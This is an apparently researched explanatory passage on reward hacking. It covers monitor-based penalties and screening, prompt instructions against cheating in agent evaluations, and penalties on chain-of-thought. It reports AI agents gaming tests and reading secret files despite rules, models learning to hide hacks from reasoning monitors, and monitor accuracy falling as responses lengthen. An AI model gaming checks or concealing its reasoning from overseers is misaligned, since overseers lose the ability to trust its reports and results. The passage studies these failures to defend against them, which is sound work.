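The researchers then left the opening in place and added a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. In the *penalty* method, a flagged response lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn. In the *screening* method, the training program left flagged responses out of the model's updates. The researchers ran each combination of method and monitor three times.

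With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero and screening kept it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly less effective because the monitor didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the function. Those solutions still earned reward, so attempts to replace the function became more common. Both methods produced models that solved more problems honestly than models trained without the loophole, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain.

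A perfect monitor is mainly useful as a reference point. To identify every wrong solution that passed, it has to use the real tests, and a developer who can run those tests reliably could simply make them the checker. The imperfect monitors are closer to what a developer would have:

- **A perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed.** With a penalty, hacking averaged 15%, and one of the three runs learned the exploit.
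- **A probe**, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was only about 80% accurate during training, but with a penalty it kept hacking at 0% in all three runs.
- **A judging model**, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. With a penalty it gave some protection, but the model learned less about programming. With screening, two of the three runs learned the exploit.

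The probe worked better than a more accurate monitor, so overall accuracy did not reliably predict how well a monitor would work. The kind of mistake matters because a penalty lowers the reward for honest solutions that a monitor wrongly flags, while screening discards them and gives more influence to any hack that gets through. At equal monitor accuracy, screening reduced programming ability slightly less, but the penalty prevented hacks better.

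The reward scheme explains one way a penalty can fail. A properly formatted answer earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. The penalty took away 3, so a hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5, like an ordinary wrong answer. A hack that it missed earned 3.5. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average is

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8.$$

Hacking therefore still earned more reward than failing honestly. If the monitor catches a share $r$ of hacks, the penalty must exceed $3/r$ points to remove this advantage, which is about 3.3 points if it catches 90% of hacks and 4.3 if it catches 70%. A larger penalty also takes away more reward whenever the monitor wrongly flags an honest solution.

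The monitor is a second checker, and training can lead a model to exploit its faults too. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training. In one run the responses grew much longer, and the judging model was worse at spotting hacks in long responses. These runs were too few to show that the models had learned to evade the monitor. Correcting training with audits, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, likewise depends on the audits staying reliable as the model changes.

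The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which gave partial protection that varied greatly between runs. All the results come from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, and most concern a single exploit. None of the methods addressed the other two failures. A model that has stopped replacing the test function can still write code that is hard to maintain, or recall a published solution.

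### Telling agents not to cheat

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes much less work than retraining the model or building a new checker. Kouremetis tested how effective such an instruction could be in the audit of 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. The agents could search the web and run commands while looking for a secret string, and each model attempted every challenge under three conditions.

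In the first condition, the agent received no instruction about cheating. In the second, it was told to solve the challenge "legitimately", without looking up the solution or reading the secret from the surrounding system. In the third, it was also told that the evaluation was monitored and given a list of forbidden actions, any of which would mean automatic failure. A language model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the logs and counted both successful and failed attempts to cheat.

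| Result | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs with cheating through the test system | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The standard-instruction figures cover 21 models, because one model stopped working under that prompt. Some runs used both methods of cheating, so the last two rows can't be added.

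The instructions made the scores a better measure of what the agents could do. Discarding the cheated passes from the first condition left 26.1% of tasks solved. Under the severe instruction, the agents solved 34.4% honestly, so they could probably have solved some of the discarded tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheated passes had therefore understated the agents' ability, while counting them had overstated it.

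The drop in cheating could have at least two causes, neither of which requires a lasting change in the model. An agent that searches for a published solution may not know that this is forbidden. Telling it so remedies a vague objective by clarifying the stated criterion. The severe prompt also tells the agent that someone is watching and that cheating won't benefit it, so part of the prompt's effect may disappear where the agent expects no monitoring.

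The kind of cheating also changed. At first, nearly all of it was web searches. In 20 of the 43 runs with cheating under the severe prompt, the agents used the test system to cheat, for example by reading the file that held the secret. The prompt explicitly banned this too, so the agents weren't exploiting an omission. Seven models tried this method only under the severe prompt.

The evidence that prompts suppressed web searches is much stronger than the evidence that they drove agents to something else. The increase from 15 runs to 20 is five out of 506, and each model attempted each task only once per condition. Kouremetis estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. Kouremetis writes in a summary that the instructions backfired in four models, but according to the full paper those increases were within the noise.

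Some differences between models were too large to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of tasks without an instruction and on none with the severe instruction. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% in all three conditions. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that an instruction not to hack cut Claude Mythos Preview's cheating on impossible computer tasks from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. An evaluator can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another.

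Under the severe instruction, eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Blocking the web and moving the secret out of reach would have stopped those methods however the agent responded to the prompt.

### Penalising what a model writes

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, showed that a weaker model acting as a monitor could detect exploits by reading a stronger model's reasoning, often more effectively than by checking its actions and outputs alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward improved the agents when optimisation was light. But with enough optimisation, they learned to hide their intentions from the monitor, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

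*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar mistake at Google, which accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well during a training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

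During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that researchers associate with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on reasoning caused the model to mention its hacks less often, although it comes from comparing two small runs.

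A rough calculation shows how misleading it could be to count only the hacks a model mentions in its reasoning. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, about 11 silent and 89 mentioned. If hacks rose by 26%, as the solution features associated with them did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a 10% improvement, although silent hacks had quadrupled. The real numbers may differ, because the 26% refers to associated features and not to confirmed hacks. The comparison with the other run also covers only what the model mentioned, so it doesn't show that the penalty increased hacking.

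The model's reasoning had been useful as evidence partly because nothing rewarded the model for changing it. Once the penalty applied, not mentioning a shortcut became a proxy for not taking one, and the model learned to satisfy the proxy. An attempt to reduce cheating had therefore produced reward hacking in the narrow sense. A developer can avoid this by penalising shortcuts in the finished work, which still discourages them, and keeping the reasoning out of the reward.

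A later stage of training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes one that rewards reasoning that carries information about the model's final answer. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one trained against a monitor. More informative reasoning helps an investigator find cheating, but it doesn't fix any flaw in the checker.

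### Opportunity and disposition

How often an agent gets undeserved credit depends on both the checker and the agent. Let $o$ be the share of tasks with an exploitable opening, $a$ the probability that the agent tries to use an opening when there is one, and $s$ the probability that an attempt succeeds. The share of tasks with a successful exploit is then

$$o\times a\times s.$$

If 20% of tasks have an opening ($o$), the agent tries to exploit 30% of those ($a$), and half the attempts succeed, then the agent exploits 3% of all tasks. Isolating the checker might halve $o$, and training might halve $a$. Doing both would reduce the rate to 0.75% if neither change affected the other numbers, but in practice they can. When Poolside removed a project's later history from its test environment, its agents searched for the same fixes on GitHub. If an agent still tends to take shortcuts, closing one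 opening may make it search harder for another.

Closing the openings for hacks also hides a model's disposition to use them. The models in CAISI's Cybench logs never guessed a secret answer correctly, so their scores did not show that all of them had tried. That disposition can matter on other tasks. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to hack tasks where hacking did little harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised successful hacking from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the effect could be weaker in real work. Still, the results give some support to the warning in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

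Training an agent not to cheat isn't enough either, because a checker can be wrong about honest work. An agent may in good faith write a date function that fails on a rare input, and a weak test suite will accept it. Many of the wrong programs that passed the original tests in Zhang's experiment were ordinary mistakes like this. An honest agent can also pass by recalling a published repair without knowing where it came from.

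Every model in Gray Swan's tracker faced the same scenarios, so the wide differences in their cheating rates must come largely from the models and how their developers trained them. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million runs. The rate in ordinary work may be quite different, because Gray Swan's scenarios tempt agents to cheat. Still, a developer running agents on that scale has good reason to remove known opportunities to cheat, even for the model that cheats least.

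The two remedies support each other most clearly during training. The Qwen models that never could earn reward by replacing the test function didn't replace it later, when they had the chance. Closing the opening had prevented the disposition from forming. But closing an opening may not remove a disposition that a model already has. To find out whether an agent would use an opening, a developer also needs separate tests that leave some in place, such as the planted exploits in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

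Those tests have to stay out of training and can't be reused indefinitely. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model until it ignores the planted exploits may end up with a model that recognises them. peralice's honeypot results for Claude Fable 5.2 are a reason to take this possibility seriously.
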